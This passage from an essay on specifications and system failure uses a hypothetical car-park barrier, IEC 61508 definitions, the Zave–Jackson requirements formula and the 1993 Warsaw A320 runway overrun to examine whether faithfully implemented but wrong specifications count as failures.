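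Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but their detailed analysis points more to difficulty than to ambiguity. The programmers were responsible for the most widespread mistake, which was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Ron and colleagues found a real ambiguity, about how to measure an angle, in only two of the 15 launch conditions.

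Their experiment also shows why such studies tend to undercount specification faults. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program that followed the same specification. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. If the specification called for launching an interceptor at the wrong moment, those 27 programs would still match the reference program, and the experiment would record no failure.

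### If the hardware worked, did the software fail?

After the woman's accident, an investigator tests the loop, the detector, the wiring and the motor, finds nothing wrong, and reasons as follows:

1. The barrier failed.
2. Its hardware did not fail.
3. The barrier consists of hardware and software.
4. Therefore, its software failed.

The conclusion does not follow. The premises are that the barrier failed, that its hardware did not fail, and that the barrier is made up of hardware and software. None of these connects the failure of a whole with the failure of its parts. Suppose the detector's maker uses a closed contact to mean "vehicle", but the programmer was told that it means "clear". The detector and the program could each meet its own specification, and the arm would still come down on every car.

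The missing premise is that a whole fails if and only if one of its parts does:

*F*(*b*) ⇔ *F*(*h*) or *F*(*s*)

This premise makes the argument valid, since ruling out *F*(*h*) leaves only *F*(*s*). The investigator needs only its left-to-right half. The right-to-left half is false for systems that tolerate faults, such as a barrier that keeps working after one of its two detectors breaks, unless we count only the parts whose failure can make the whole fail. But the left-to-right half is also false, because the barrier failed the woman even though its hardware worked and its program did what the specification required.

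One remedy is to count the specification, *d*, as a third part of the system:

*F*(*b*) ⇔ *F*(*h*) or *F*(*s*) or *F*(*d*)

The investigator can then correctly conclude only that the software or the specification failed. If the program matches the specification, the fault is in the specification.

The main reason to count the specification as part of the system is that an investigator can then easily say that the barrier's specification was wrong. Garnsworthy advises keeping the specification outside the system and saying that a thing fails *with respect to* it. On that approach, the program needs a specification of its own, because the barrier's specification mentions an arm and the program has no arm. We then need a rule for combining the parts' specifications, and a proof that together they guarantee what the whole is supposed to do. If the proof failed, we would have found another possible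 cause of the accident, which is that the parts' specifications were too weak in combination. But even a complete theory of this kind would not let the investigator conclude that the barrier's specification was wrong, because that specification is the standard for everything else.

Treating the specification as a component creates several problems. If the specification can fail, it must fail to match something, so we still need the intended function as a separate standard. The specification also fits badly with the definition of a component as a system that interacts with others, because it delivers no service and may be lying in a filing cabinet when the arm comes down. It is hard to say whether it failed on the day the owner signed it or on the day of the accident. The owner could also turn the barrier into a different system by amending a page, without anyone touching the controller.

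Jones's double chain avoids most of these drawbacks. It places the document outside the barrier and treats it as the product of a development team that can itself fail. That failure leaves a fault in the controller's program. The investigator can then conclude that either the software failed to meet its specification or the people who specified it failed to describe what the barrier was for. But to decide whether those people failed, the investigator still has to find out what the owner wanted.

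## Do systematic failures include errors of specification and design?

An investigator might hope to learn from a safety standard what the barrier was supposed to do. The general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on what a system does. In Ladkin's example of a railway level crossing (*An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, 2008), functional safety covers whether the barriers come down when a train approaches, but not whether their paint contains lead.

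IEC 61508 classifies every failure of a safety-related system as either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. The IEC lists specification mistakes among the causes of systematic failures, so the category includes failures that result from these mistakes, but not the mistakes themselves. However, the IEC defines failure by a "required function", and "required" can mean either what somebody wrote down or what people needed, so a system that follows a mistaken specification may or may not count as having failed.

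### The definitions side by side

The IEC also publishes a dictionary, the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*, reproduce the definitions from its 1990 chapter 191. The final draft of IEC 61508's Part 4, which the IEC (1997) circulated a year before the first edition, keeps the vocabulary's definitions of "failure" and "error" but defines "fault" differently.

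| Term | Vocabulary, chapter 191 | IEC 61508-4, 1997 draft | Dependability theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The end of an item's ability to perform a required function | The same, for a "functional unit" | The event in which delivered service deviates from correct service |
| Fault | The state of being unable to perform a required function | An abnormal condition that may reduce or remove the ability to perform a required function | The judged or supposed cause of an error |
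| Error | A discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one | The same | The part of the system's state that may lead to a failure |

In 2015 the IEC replaced chapter 191 with a new part, 192, which defines failure as the loss of the ability to "perform as required". The new wording covers how an item performs its function as well as whether it does. A barrier arm that comes down on somebody while closing the lane has performed its function, but not as required. The definition still leaves open who sets the requirements.

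ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, defines a systematic fault as one that leads to failure deterministically and that only process or design measures can prevent. It defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the "design intent".

The 1990 vocabulary defines a fault as a state of an item, while IEC 61508 defines it as a possible cause of trouble, which is closer to its meaning in dependability theory. The IEC relates the two definitions in a diagram of functional units nested inside one another, like the cable inside the barrier. A small unit that has failed can no longer perform a required function, and this state may produce an error in the larger unit around it. The diagram labels the state "Entity X" because it is both the condition of the small unit and the cause of trouble in the larger one.

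In the car park, Entity X is the broken wire. It is a fault under the vocabulary because the cable can no longer carry a signal, and under IEC 61508 because it may stop the barrier from working.

The missing line about pedestrians is harder to classify because no failure had to occur before it. In both vocabularies, the IEC accepts that a fault can exist without an earlier failure, and gives a design fault as its example. By the 1990 definition, the barrier has been in a state of fault since it was installed if its required function includes not hitting pedestrians. Otherwise, it has never had a fault of this kind.

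Lundteigen and Rausand also order the events differently, as error, failure, fault, whereas dependability theory has fault, error, failure. In their graph, an item's performance drifts away from its target. The drift is an error as long as it stays within the acceptable deviation. When it exceeds that, the item fails and is then in a fault state. Their example is a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If its target were 10 seconds, a valve that took 12 would show an error without having failed.

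Aerospace uses yet another set of terms. In the mailing-list exchange *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, Ladkin (2015) agreed with the engineer José Faria that the main aerospace safety standards do not match Laprie's taxonomy. Ladkin thought engineers and computer scientists in the industry had a professional duty to learn each other's terms and know where they conflict.

### A mistake that waits for its trigger

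The IEC defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can eliminate that cause. Applied to the barrier, the test has four steps:

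1. Somebody makes a mistake, and it stays in the system. The specifier left out pedestrians, so the program lowers the arm whoever is underneath.
2. A triggering condition arises. The woman is under the arm three seconds after a car has left the detector.
3. The failure follows, and would follow every time. A technician could reproduce it with a shop-window dummy.
4. Ordinary repair does not help. A new controller with the same program would lower the arm on the next pedestrian too, so somebody has to change the design, for instance by adding a light beam.

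ISO/TR 12489, a technical report of 2013 on calculating the reliability of safety systems, presents these steps in a diagram that Lundteigen and Rausand adapt. The diagram starts from a pre-existing fault, *x*. With probability *p*, a condition arises that can trigger *x*, and a systematic failure follows. With probability 1 − *p*, no such condition arises and nothing happens. Chance affects only the trigger. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, part of a drilling-industry glossary that reprints definitions from ISO/TR 12489, has the same idea in words: a systematic failure occurs "with a probability equal to 1" once its conditions are met. So

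P(failure) = P(trigger) × P(failure, given the trigger) = *p* × 1 = *p*.

The glossary's definition of a systematic failure appears under the heading "Systemic Failure", although it includes a warning not to confuse the two. In ISO/TR 12489, a systemic failure is a failure of a whole system that cannot be described simply in terms of the failures of its components. If the woman's accident was a failure at all, it seems to have been both systematic and systemic, because it followed from a standing mistake and happened while every component worked.

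The texts leave little doubt that a systematic failure can start with a mistake in the specification. In a note to the definition of systematic failure, the IEC gives as example causes human error in the safety requirements specification; in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of the hardware; and in the design or implementation of the software. The definition in ISO/TR 12489 also allows for causes in the specification. Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce a chart from the same report that lists "specification error" under both hardware and software. An article in the ILO Encyclopaedia about an early draft of IEC 61508 also counts errors in the requirements specification as systematic faults.

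The boundary with random failure is less clear. The barrier's wire broke after years of vibration, which is a degradation mechanism, so its failure was random. But the installer had run the wire past the arm's pivot, where a new wire would also wear through. Only rerouting it would remove the cause, which makes the failure systematic. The IEC writes that failures are either random or systematic, yet this one fits both definitions. The PDS method, a Norwegian approach that Lundteigen and Rausand describe, limits random hardware failures to ageing under natural and foreseen stresses, and classes failures from excessive vibration as systematic. Under PDS, the classification of the wire's failure depends on whether the designers had foreseen that much vibration.

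Human slips are similarly hard to classify. If an attendant lowers the arm by hand in a moment of inattention, the failure is not random in IEC 61508's sense, because no hardware has degraded. It must therefore be classed as systematic, although there may be no lasting mistake to correct. ISO/TR 12489 adds a class for such cases, random human failures, which includes lapses in routine work.

### Two readings of "required"

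If "required" means written in the safety requirements specification, the IEC's definition of failure is specification-based, and so a wrong requirement that engineers implement faithfully cannot cause a failure. Yet the IEC lists human error in that specification as a cause of systematic failures.

Suppose instead that "required" means "needed". A pressure vessel will burst unless a valve shuts within 10 seconds, but somebody mistyped the limit as 15 in the specification. The valve shuts in 12 seconds and the vessel bursts. The valve met its specification but didn't shut as quickly as the plant needed, so on the second reading this is a systematic failure caused by the mistyped number.

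The written reading can be partly defended, because a project has more than one document. In the IEC 61508 procedure, as Ladkin describes it, engineers first analyse the hazards, then write overall safety requirements, then allocate these to parts of the system, and then specify each electronic system in detail. A mistake in a later document can make the system depart from an earlier one. If the barrier's overall requirements had included "the arm must not strike pedestrians", and the specifier had left that line out of the detailed specification, the accident would have been a failure to meet a written requirement.

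This doesn't help with a hazard that nobody wrote down, and Ladkin gives a reason to expect such hazards. The standard's lifecycle diagram has a single stage for hazard analysis, near the beginning, but engineers cannot express some hazards until they have a design. At a level crossing, nobody can ask what happens when the cable between the train sensor and the processor breaks until a designer has included one. The standard calls for further analysis if later decisions change the basis of the first. Ladkin objects that it treats further analysis as something that may be necessary, when it is inevitable.

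Several passages in the 1997 draft support the second reading. The IEC defines a safety-related system as one that implements the required safety functions "necessary to achieve or maintain a safe state" of the equipment it controls. What is necessary depends on the equipment and its surroundings, whatever the specification says. The definition of error distinguishes a "true" value from a "specified" one. The draft also defines animation as simulating a specification so that people can watch the behaviour it describes. The IEC recommends animation because it can give extra confidence that a system meets the "real requirements". If the real requirements were just the specified ones, watching the specified behaviour could not reveal anything about them.

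Other passages support the written reading. According to the IEC, a safety requirements specification contains "all the requirements of the safety functions" that the systems have to perform, which seems to leave no requirement outside the document. But this could equally describe what a good specification contains, in which case a requirement that somebody forgot to write down would still be a requirement.

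The IEC's entry on validation is harder to explain away. It first defines validation as confirming that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use, but a note then describes this as showing that the system meets the safety requirements specification "in all respects". By the note's description, the valve that closed in 12 seconds would pass validation.

Two details of the definitions also count against reading "required" as "needed". A safety function relates to a specific hazardous event, so if nobody has identified the event, it is unclear whether the system has any function to perform. And a failure is the *end* of an ability, but the barrier never had the ability to detect pedestrians and so could not lose it.

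The second edition (2010) removes the second problem. It widens the definition of failure to include operation in any way other than as required, and a note explains that this is to include systematic failures due to deficiencies in, for example, the specification or the software. This is probably the best evidence for the second reading, since a system that follows a deficient specification does not depart from it.

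Single words in the standard don't deserve much weight, however, because Ladkin finds its definitions poor by the usual criteria of precision and clarity. Ladkin's example is a car's airbag, which protects people in a crash but doesn't return the car to a safe state. Read literally, the definition of a safety function excludes the airbag, so Ladkin suggests treating it as an "honorary" one.

On balance, the text supports reading "required" as what is needed when engineers ask whether a system has failed, and as what is written in the specification when they test it. A system can therefore pass validation and later suffer a systematic failure even if neither the system nor the specification has changed. Engineers rely heavily on the specification in everyday work. Jahanian (2025) explains in *What was Said, What was not Said* that engineers in the process industry must configure their safety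 systems to comply with a documented specification, and that developing an effective one can be difficult.

The second reading doesn't make need purely a matter of fact, either. The IEC defines the necessary risk reduction as the reduction that keeps risk at or below a tolerable level. Risk is tolerable if it is acceptable "based on the current values of society", and Ladkin points out that the definition doesn't specify who accepts it. This hardly matters for the valve, because nobody wants the vessel to burst, but it matters more for a barrier that might dent a shopping trolley.

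The "design intent" of ISO 26262 lies between the two readings. It would include the mistyped 15, because the designer meant 10. The missing pedestrians would not clearly be included if the designer meant the arm to come down after three seconds without considering pedestrians. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers hazards from intended functions that are inadequate.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, show why it matters whether "required" means written or needed. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* (Appicharla, 2023) quotes a paper by Daniels and Tudor on the aircraft's MCAS software, which could push the nose down. They write that the software "implemented its requirements correctly", but that those requirements led to full nose-down trim after a sensor had failed. In this description, the sensor failed under either meaning, but the software failed only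 if "required" means needed. In that case, its failure was systematic and the broken sensor triggered it.

Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should concentrate on writing better requirements, and that formal methods can ensure that requirements are complete and consistent. Formal methods can find contradictions in a text, but not a need missing from it. Appicharla criticises this kind of analysis for ignoring fallible decisions by people higher up in the organisations involved. On that view, the wrong requirement also needs to be explained.

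### Can a systematic failure have a rate?

Reliability engineers like to quantify failures, for example as a rate per million hours. The IEC considers this reasonable for random hardware failures, because many components wearing out at different times produce a predictable overall rate. It does not consider it reasonable for systematic failures, because people "cannot easily" predict the events that lead to them.

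Lundteigen and Rausand note a possible reply: if the triggering condition occurs at random, one can argue that the systematic failure does too. Suppose 400 cars leave the car park each day and that, once in 20,000 departures, somebody is under the arm when it comes down. The barrier then hits people at a rate of

400 / 20,000 = 0.02 a day,

or one person every 50 days. Each accident is fully deterministic once somebody is standing there, but the accidents still have a frequency.

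This is compatible with the IEC's wording, since the IEC says only that engineers cannot accurately quantify the rate, not that there isn't one. Anyone who can calculate the rate for the barrier already knows about the fault and should correct it instead. The faults that matter most for a prediction are the ones nobody has found, and nobody knows what triggers them or how often those triggers occur.

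One could ignore the triggers and count failures in service. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, operators often see higher failure rates than manufacturers suggest. Manufacturers report mainly random hardware failures and can argue that their methods have kept systematic faults out. Operators' figures include systematic failures, some of which happen only once because someone corrects the cause properly, while others recur. So systematic failures appear in the statistics, but past counts are a poor guide to the future if engineers correct faults as they find them. The rate would also change if the owner moved the same barrier to a hospital, where more people walk through the exit. This doesn't sharply separate systematic failures from random ones, since a wire also wears faster in some places than in others.

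The disagreement can be heated, at least over software. Daniels and Tudor called their paper *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Ladkin found it odd to have to answer suggestions that software reliability did not exist, when respected scientists had worked in the field for four decades.

In the introduction to the second edition of IEC 61508, the IEC (2010) concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard nevertheless allows engineers to claim that a safety function has reached its numerical target if they have met all the standard's requirements. The strictest target for a single system in frequent or continuous use is an average of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, produced by the consultancy Kenexis, explains that the usual calculations cover the probability of failure from random hardware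 faults. For systematic faults, engineers rely on having followed the prescribed methods.

A mistake in the specification can make such a figure meaningless. The barrier that hits 0.02 people a day hits about 8 × 10⁻⁴ people an hour, which is more than 800,000 times the strictest target, however good its hardware is. Whether this contradicts the supplier's figure depends again on which of the two readings of "required" is used. If "required" means written in the specification, the accidents are not failures and do not contradict the figure.

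Duplicating the controller would not help either. If two controllers had to agree before lowering the arm, and made their mistakes independently, they would wrongly lower it only once in 400 million departures. But controllers built from the same specification share its mistakes, as with N-version programming, so the figure stays at one in 20,000. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore recommend defences against systematic faults as an efficient way to prevent common-cause failures, in which several channels of a redundant system fail together.

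### The third edition

The second edition is in force in early December 2026, but the IEC has nearly finished its replacement. It registered the final text of Part 4, which contains the definitions, on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The IEC's (2026) summary of changes to Part 4 lists new or modified definitions for software tools, diagnostic functions, the independence of assessors, common causes and classes of software technology related to artificial intelligence. The list does not include failure or systematic failure, although the summary also mentions various clarifications.

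The draft that the IEC (2025) circulated for a vote changes the definition of human error in a way that could matter for specification mistakes. In the 1997 draft, a human error is an action or inaction that "produces an unintended result". In the 2025 draft, it is a discrepancy between what somebody did or omitted and the "intended or required" action. Suppose a specifier fills in every box on the company's form, but the form has no box for pedestrians. The result is unintended, so this is a human error under the 1997 definition. Under the 2025 definition it may not be, because the specifier did what they intended and what the procedure required, unless "required" also means needed.

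## What counts as meeting a specification that is incomplete, ambiguous or wrong about the world?

Ladkin gives the example of a refrigerator with no plug. It is incorrect by the specification "keeps things cold", because without electricity it keeps nothing cold. But it is correct by a specification that allows any behaviour at all. Correctness must therefore be a relation between a system and a specification, rather than a property of the system alone, as weight is.

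To make this relation exact, treat a specification as a condition on behaviours. If *A* is again the set of behaviours that the specification allows, and *B* is the set that the system can produce, the system meets the specification when

*B* ⊆ *A*,

which means that the specification allows every behaviour the system can produce. A barrier that lowers its arm at the right time on a million occasions and too early on one does not meet its specification.

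In Ladkin's example, *A* contains every behaviour. If a specification contradicts itself, *A* is empty. Adding a condition to a specification can only remove behaviours from *A*, so leaving one out makes the specification easier to meet.

Whether the specification is good depends on a different comparison, between *A* and the set *I* of behaviours that fit the intended function. If *A* ⊆ *I*, any system that meets the specification also does what people wanted. Otherwise, they have to rely on luck or on a programmer who does more than the specification requires. Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, explains that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra saw a specification as a firewall between what he called correctness (whether the program satisfies the specification) and pleasantness (whether we would like to have a program that does).

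### Silence as permission

The formal description of lowering the arm had a precondition, that the arm is up and the input has shown "clear" for three seconds. The description sets no requirements for states where the precondition is false. If the power returns after a cut with the arm halfway down, the precondition is false, so the controller may lower the arm, raise it, or move it up and down indefinitely. Many formal methods allow any behavior when a precondition is false, although some forbid the operation from starting.

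The convention is useful because it divides the work. Whoever starts an operation has to make sure that the precondition holds, and whoever writes the operation can ignore all other cases. The danger is that nobody checks the precondition. Jackson describes a lift program that assumes the lift is at a floor with its motor off when the program starts. Jackson thinks a verification tool should point this assumption out to the developer even if the formal description of the lift confirms it, because such assumptions are easy to make and the real lift may not fit them.

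Some gaps in a specification are deliberate and others are oversights. The car park's owner may not care whether the arm takes 1.2 or 1.4 seconds to come down, and leaving this open lets the installer choose a cheaper motor. The owner probably never thought about an arm stuck halfway. The set *A* contains all the behaviours that the specification allows, so it does not distinguish the two kinds of gap. To tell them apart, an engineer has to describe the permitted behaviour to the owner and ask whether it would be acceptable. It also helps to state deliberate gaps in the specification, for example by writing "the installer may choose the speed", because the remaining gaps are then more likely to be oversights.

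Lecturers at the University of Waterloo teach that once a team has chosen a set of requirements to build, the requirements for handling exceptions "are there, even if you have not written them down". They warn that discovering such a requirement during coding costs ten times as much as determining it beforehand. Their view makes sense only if a requirement can exist without being written down, as it can under the function-based definition.

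The opposite convention, which forbids everything the specification does not mention, also requires somebody to decide which unmentioned circumstances matter. It would stop the arm from coming down while a pedestrian was in the lane, but it would also stop the arm from coming down in snow or on a Tuesday, because the specification does not mention those either.

### Several readings

Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, repeat an example from the computer scientist David Harel, who found three requirements for the same behaviour in different parts of the documents for a chemical plant. The first requires a message to the operator whenever the system sends the signal HOT. The second requires a message when the system sends HOT and the temperature is above 60 degrees. The third requires a message on the screen at maximum temperature, "unless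 no operator is on the site except when T<60deg".

The last requirement is hard to understand, but the other two can be read together in at least two clear ways. Both may apply as written, in which case the one about 60 degrees is redundant. Or its author may have meant it to narrow the other, so that the operator gets a message only above 60 degrees.

If engineers can list the readings, they can work out the set of allowed behaviours for each one, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, and sort what the system does into three groups:

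- **Allowed on every reading:** the system sends a message when HOT occurs at 70 degrees.
- **Allowed on no reading:** it sends no message when HOT occurs at 70 degrees.
- **Allowed on some readings only:** it sends a message when HOT occurs at 50 degrees.

A cautious supplier can often avoid a dispute by building a system whose behaviour is allowed on every reading of the specification. That is impossible here, because at 50 degrees sending a message violates the specification on one reading and not sending it violates the specification on the other. The supplier therefore has to ask which reading is intended.

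A system meets the specification on a given reading only if all its behaviours lie in the set *A*ᵢ for that reading. Suppose the plant's system sends a message at 50 degrees on some occasions but not on others. Each behaviour is allowed on one of the readings, but no single reading allows them all, so the system does not meet the specification on any reading.

Many ambiguities come from ordinary nouns. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight, and whether one flight can consist of two legs flown by different planes. Jackson proposes choosing a few basic terms for things that people can recognise reliably, and defining everything else from them. For family relationships, "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "aunt" and "second cousin".

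### A cyclist, a pedestrian and a trailer

The specification requires the barrier to lower its arm three seconds after a vehicle leaves the detector. In each of the following accidents, a car drives off the detector, the controller's input shows "clear" for three seconds, and the arm comes down and hits something. The wires, detector and controller all work as their makers intended.

Suppose a cyclist has followed the car and is still over the loop when the arm comes down, because the bicycle contains too little metal for the loop to register. If "vehicle" includes bicycles, the arm should have stayed up, but if it means "motor vehicle", the arm came down when it should have. An investigator could know everything about the loop and the bicycle and still be unable to say whether the barrier met its specification. The specifier might be able to say which reading was meant, but a specifier who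 never thought of bicycles never chose between them.

The specifier could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "lower the arm once the input has shown 'clear' for three seconds". Jackson points out that we may be unsure whether one car has hit another, but not whether somebody has hit a key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the keyboard to make that definite. The controller's input is equally definite. Under the new wording the barrier would clearly have complied, but the cyclist would have been hurt just as badly. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, instead recommends tying each term to concrete things in the world. For the barrier, that would have meant deciding whether bicycles count.

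The woman on foot is a different case, because nobody would call her a vehicle. The specification does not mention pedestrians, but it still requires the arm to come down three seconds after the car leaves the detector, even though the arm will hit her. When the arm was stuck halfway, by contrast, the gap in the specification left the controller free to do anything. A better controller that detected the woman and kept the arm up would have broken the specification.

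Finally, suppose the car is towing a boat on a trailer that is too high for the loop to sense. Everyone agrees that the trailer is part of the vehicle. The car leaves the loop, the input shows "clear", and three seconds later the arm hits the boat. The barrier as a whole did not meet its specification, because the vehicle had not left the detector. The controller did what its program required, because the program refers only to the input. Whoever wrote the program assumed that the input shows "clear" only when no vehicle is over the loop. That assumption is false for high trailers, and neither the specification nor the program states it.

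### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

In 1997, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which gives such assumptions a formal place. Zave describes its message as being that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". A course glossary based on the paper, the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, distinguishes three kinds of statement:

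- A **requirement**, *R*, describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine.
- **Domain knowledge**, *E*, describes the environment as it is without the machine, or in spite of it.
- A **specification**, *S*, describes something that engineers can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement.

Jackson's 1997 paper connects them in a formula that Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

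*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means that *R* can be derived from *E* and *S*. "Specification" has a narrower sense here than elsewhere in dependability theory, because *S* may mention only events and states that the machine shares with its environment. For the barrier's controller, these are the signal on its input, the signal from the ticket machine and the command to the motor. A simple version for the barrier is:

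- ***R*:** the arm never starts down while a vehicle is over the loop.
- ***S*:** the controller orders the arm down only when its input has shown "clear" for three seconds.
- ***E*:** the arm starts down only when the controller orders it to, and the input shows "clear" only when no vehicle is over the loop.

If the arm starts down, the controller has ordered it (by *E*), so the input shows "clear" (by *S*), so there is no vehicle over the loop (by *E*). The accident with the trailer shows that one of the premises in *E* is false, not that this reasoning is mistaken.

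*R* does not cover the woman. We can strengthen it to "the arm never starts down while a vehicle or a person is in its way", but then the derivation fails, because nothing in *E* connects the input with people. Adding "nobody walks through the exit lane" to *E* would repair the derivation, but that assumption is false. The same accident can therefore result from a missing requirement or from a false assumption, depending on what people wrote down.

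The barrier's specification lacked a line about pedestrians, but adding "do not lower the arm on pedestrians" to the controller's specification, *S*, would not help. The controller's input is the same whether or not the woman is there, so no program could satisfy that requirement. Jackson describes a similar problem with a lift whose owner wants it to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect who pressed which button or who got out. Jackson calls the solution "environment engineering", which for the barrier could mean installing a light beam.

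Jackson insists that the formula expresses a derivation and not merely an implication, *E* ∧ *S* ⇒ *R*. The difference matters when *R* holds because of a fact nobody has written down. Suppose a fence happens to keep pedestrians out of the exit lane. Then the arm hits nobody whenever *E* and *S* are true, so the implication is true. But nobody can derive *R* from *E* and *S*, because neither mentions the fence, and a gardener who removes the fence will not know that the barrier's safety depended on it.

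The statements in *E* also differ in how far people can rely on them. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates domain properties, which hold because of natural laws, from domain hypotheses, which may turn out to be false, and from expectations, which prescribe how people or equipment outside the machine should behave. It is a domain property that metal over the loop lowers its inductance, a domain hypothesis that no trailer is too high to sense, and an expectation that pedestrians will use the footpath. The owner can encourage pedestrians to do so, for example by putting up a sign.

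### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard landed in heavy rain at Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and a passenger died. The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), describes three means of braking. Each worked only under certain conditions, even if the crew had selected it:

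- **Ground spoilers**, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, extended only if the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- **Reverse thrust** worked only if the weight had compressed both shock absorbers.
- **Wheel brakes** normally worked only if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer. (Elsewhere the Commission gives this threshold as 72 knots.)

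The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had an 18-knot tailwind at touchdown, although the limit for the aircraft was 10. The pilot held the right wing low against the crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first.

| Time | Event | Distance from start of runway |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear touches down | 770 m |
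| 15:33:51 | Nose gear touches down | 1,028 m |
| 15:33:52 | Crew selects full reverse thrust | 1,113 m |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear registers contact | 1,525 m |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m |
| 15:34:02 | Full reverse thrust | 1,900 m |
| 15:34:19 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots | 2,800 m |
| 15:34:22 | Aircraft hits the embankment | 2,890 m |

The pilot tried the wheel brakes as soon as the right landing gear touched down, and asked the other pilot for help when nothing happened. None of the braking systems worked for nine seconds, during which the aircraft covered 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later.

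Water covered the runway, and three of the four main tyres were badly worn. The Commission concluded that the tyres were aquaplaning, or sliding on water without gripping the surface, probably from the beginning. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, adds that aquaplaning kept the wheels from spinning fast enough to meet the wheel-speed conditions, a link the Commission did not make. Aquaplaning probably explains only part of the delay. On the Commission's description of the logic, the wheels on both sides had to be spinning, so good grip on the right would not have released the spoilers while the left wheels were in the air or barely touching the runway.

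The shock absorbers had a different problem, which was that the wheels carried too little weight to compress them both. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes, but Leyman estimates that at 152 knots, roughly its speed at first contact, the wings still carried 51.5 tonnes, leaving 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing one shock absorber took at least 6.3 tonnes, so compressing both took at least 12.6 tonnes. Even a perfectly level landing at that speed would not have met the condition at once, and Leyman estimates that it would still have taken about four seconds.

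To apply the formula, let *G* mean that the aircraft is on the ground, *C* that its weight has compressed both shock absorbers, *W* that the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots, and *V* that they are turning fast enough for the brakes. For devices that the crew has selected, the specification *S* is:

- the spoilers extend if and only if *C* or *W*;
- reverse thrust works if and only if *C*;
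- the wheel brakes work if and only if *V*.

The designers presumably wanted to prevent the spoilers and reverse thrust from operating in the air. To derive this from *S*, they needed to know that *C* ⇒ *G* and *W* ⇒ *G* hold during landings, and nothing that happened at Warsaw contradicts either. They presumably also wanted all three devices to work on the ground, and for that they needed *G* ⇒ *C* and *G* ⇒ *V*. Both were false at Warsaw, where the aircraft was on the ground for nine seconds while *C*, *W* and *V* were all false, and *V* stayed false for about four seconds more. The Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable, so the braking logic seems to have done what *S* required. The devices failed to meet the requirement to work on the ground because the domain knowledge was wrong.

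One could object that *G* was not yet true. At first contact the wings were still carrying 88% of the weight, and only one main gear was firmly on the runway. "On the ground" is ambiguous, much as "vehicle" is for the barrier. If it means both main gears are bearing a good share of the weight, then *G* ⇒ *C* is true almost by definition, and the braking logic satisfied its requirement at Warsaw. But then the requirement was too weak, because the passengers needed the aircraft to stop before the end of the runway.

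Deriving that stronger requirement would take premises about speed, wind and the point of touchdown, some of which are expectations about what the pilots will do. Lufthansa's manual let crews add up to 20 knots when they feared windshear. According to Leyman, the speed rose to 29 knots above normal just before landing. The Commission blamed the accident on the crew's incorrect decisions, and found that design features of the aircraft and insufficient information in its manual had affected what the crew did.

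Leyman is more critical of the logic, which would have worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa allowed up to 20 knots above it, and Leyman considers the three-knot margin too small in gusty wind. Leyman calculates that the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop, but would have needed only 2,745 metres, just within the 2,800-metre runway, if braking had started without the delay and nothing else had changed. However, the calculation relies partly on Leyman's estimates of the aircraft's performance, and Leyman finds that lower speeds or a drier runway would also have prevented the accident.

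The Commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency control that would operate the spoilers and reverse thrust even when the logic's conditions were not met. This would have helped at Warsaw. But preventing reverse thrust in the air would then depend on pilots never using the control in flight.

Jackson (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Programming*, classes the Warsaw accident as a failure to model causes, together with a false alarm in 1960, when an American radar system detected the rising moon and indicated a Soviet missile launch. Designers who treat a signal as equivalent to a fact about the world can miss something true, as at Warsaw, where the aircraft was on the ground without producing the expected signals, or accept something false, as with the radar.

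### Ways of finding gaps

Engineers can find gaps in requirements by translating them into a formal language. Ladkin and Sieker describe a project that did this for an aircraft's flight guidance system. The engineers had expected the original English requirements to be complete, unambiguous and consistent, but they changed virtually all of them. Translation forces people to choose between readings, but it cannot supply a need that is missing from the text.

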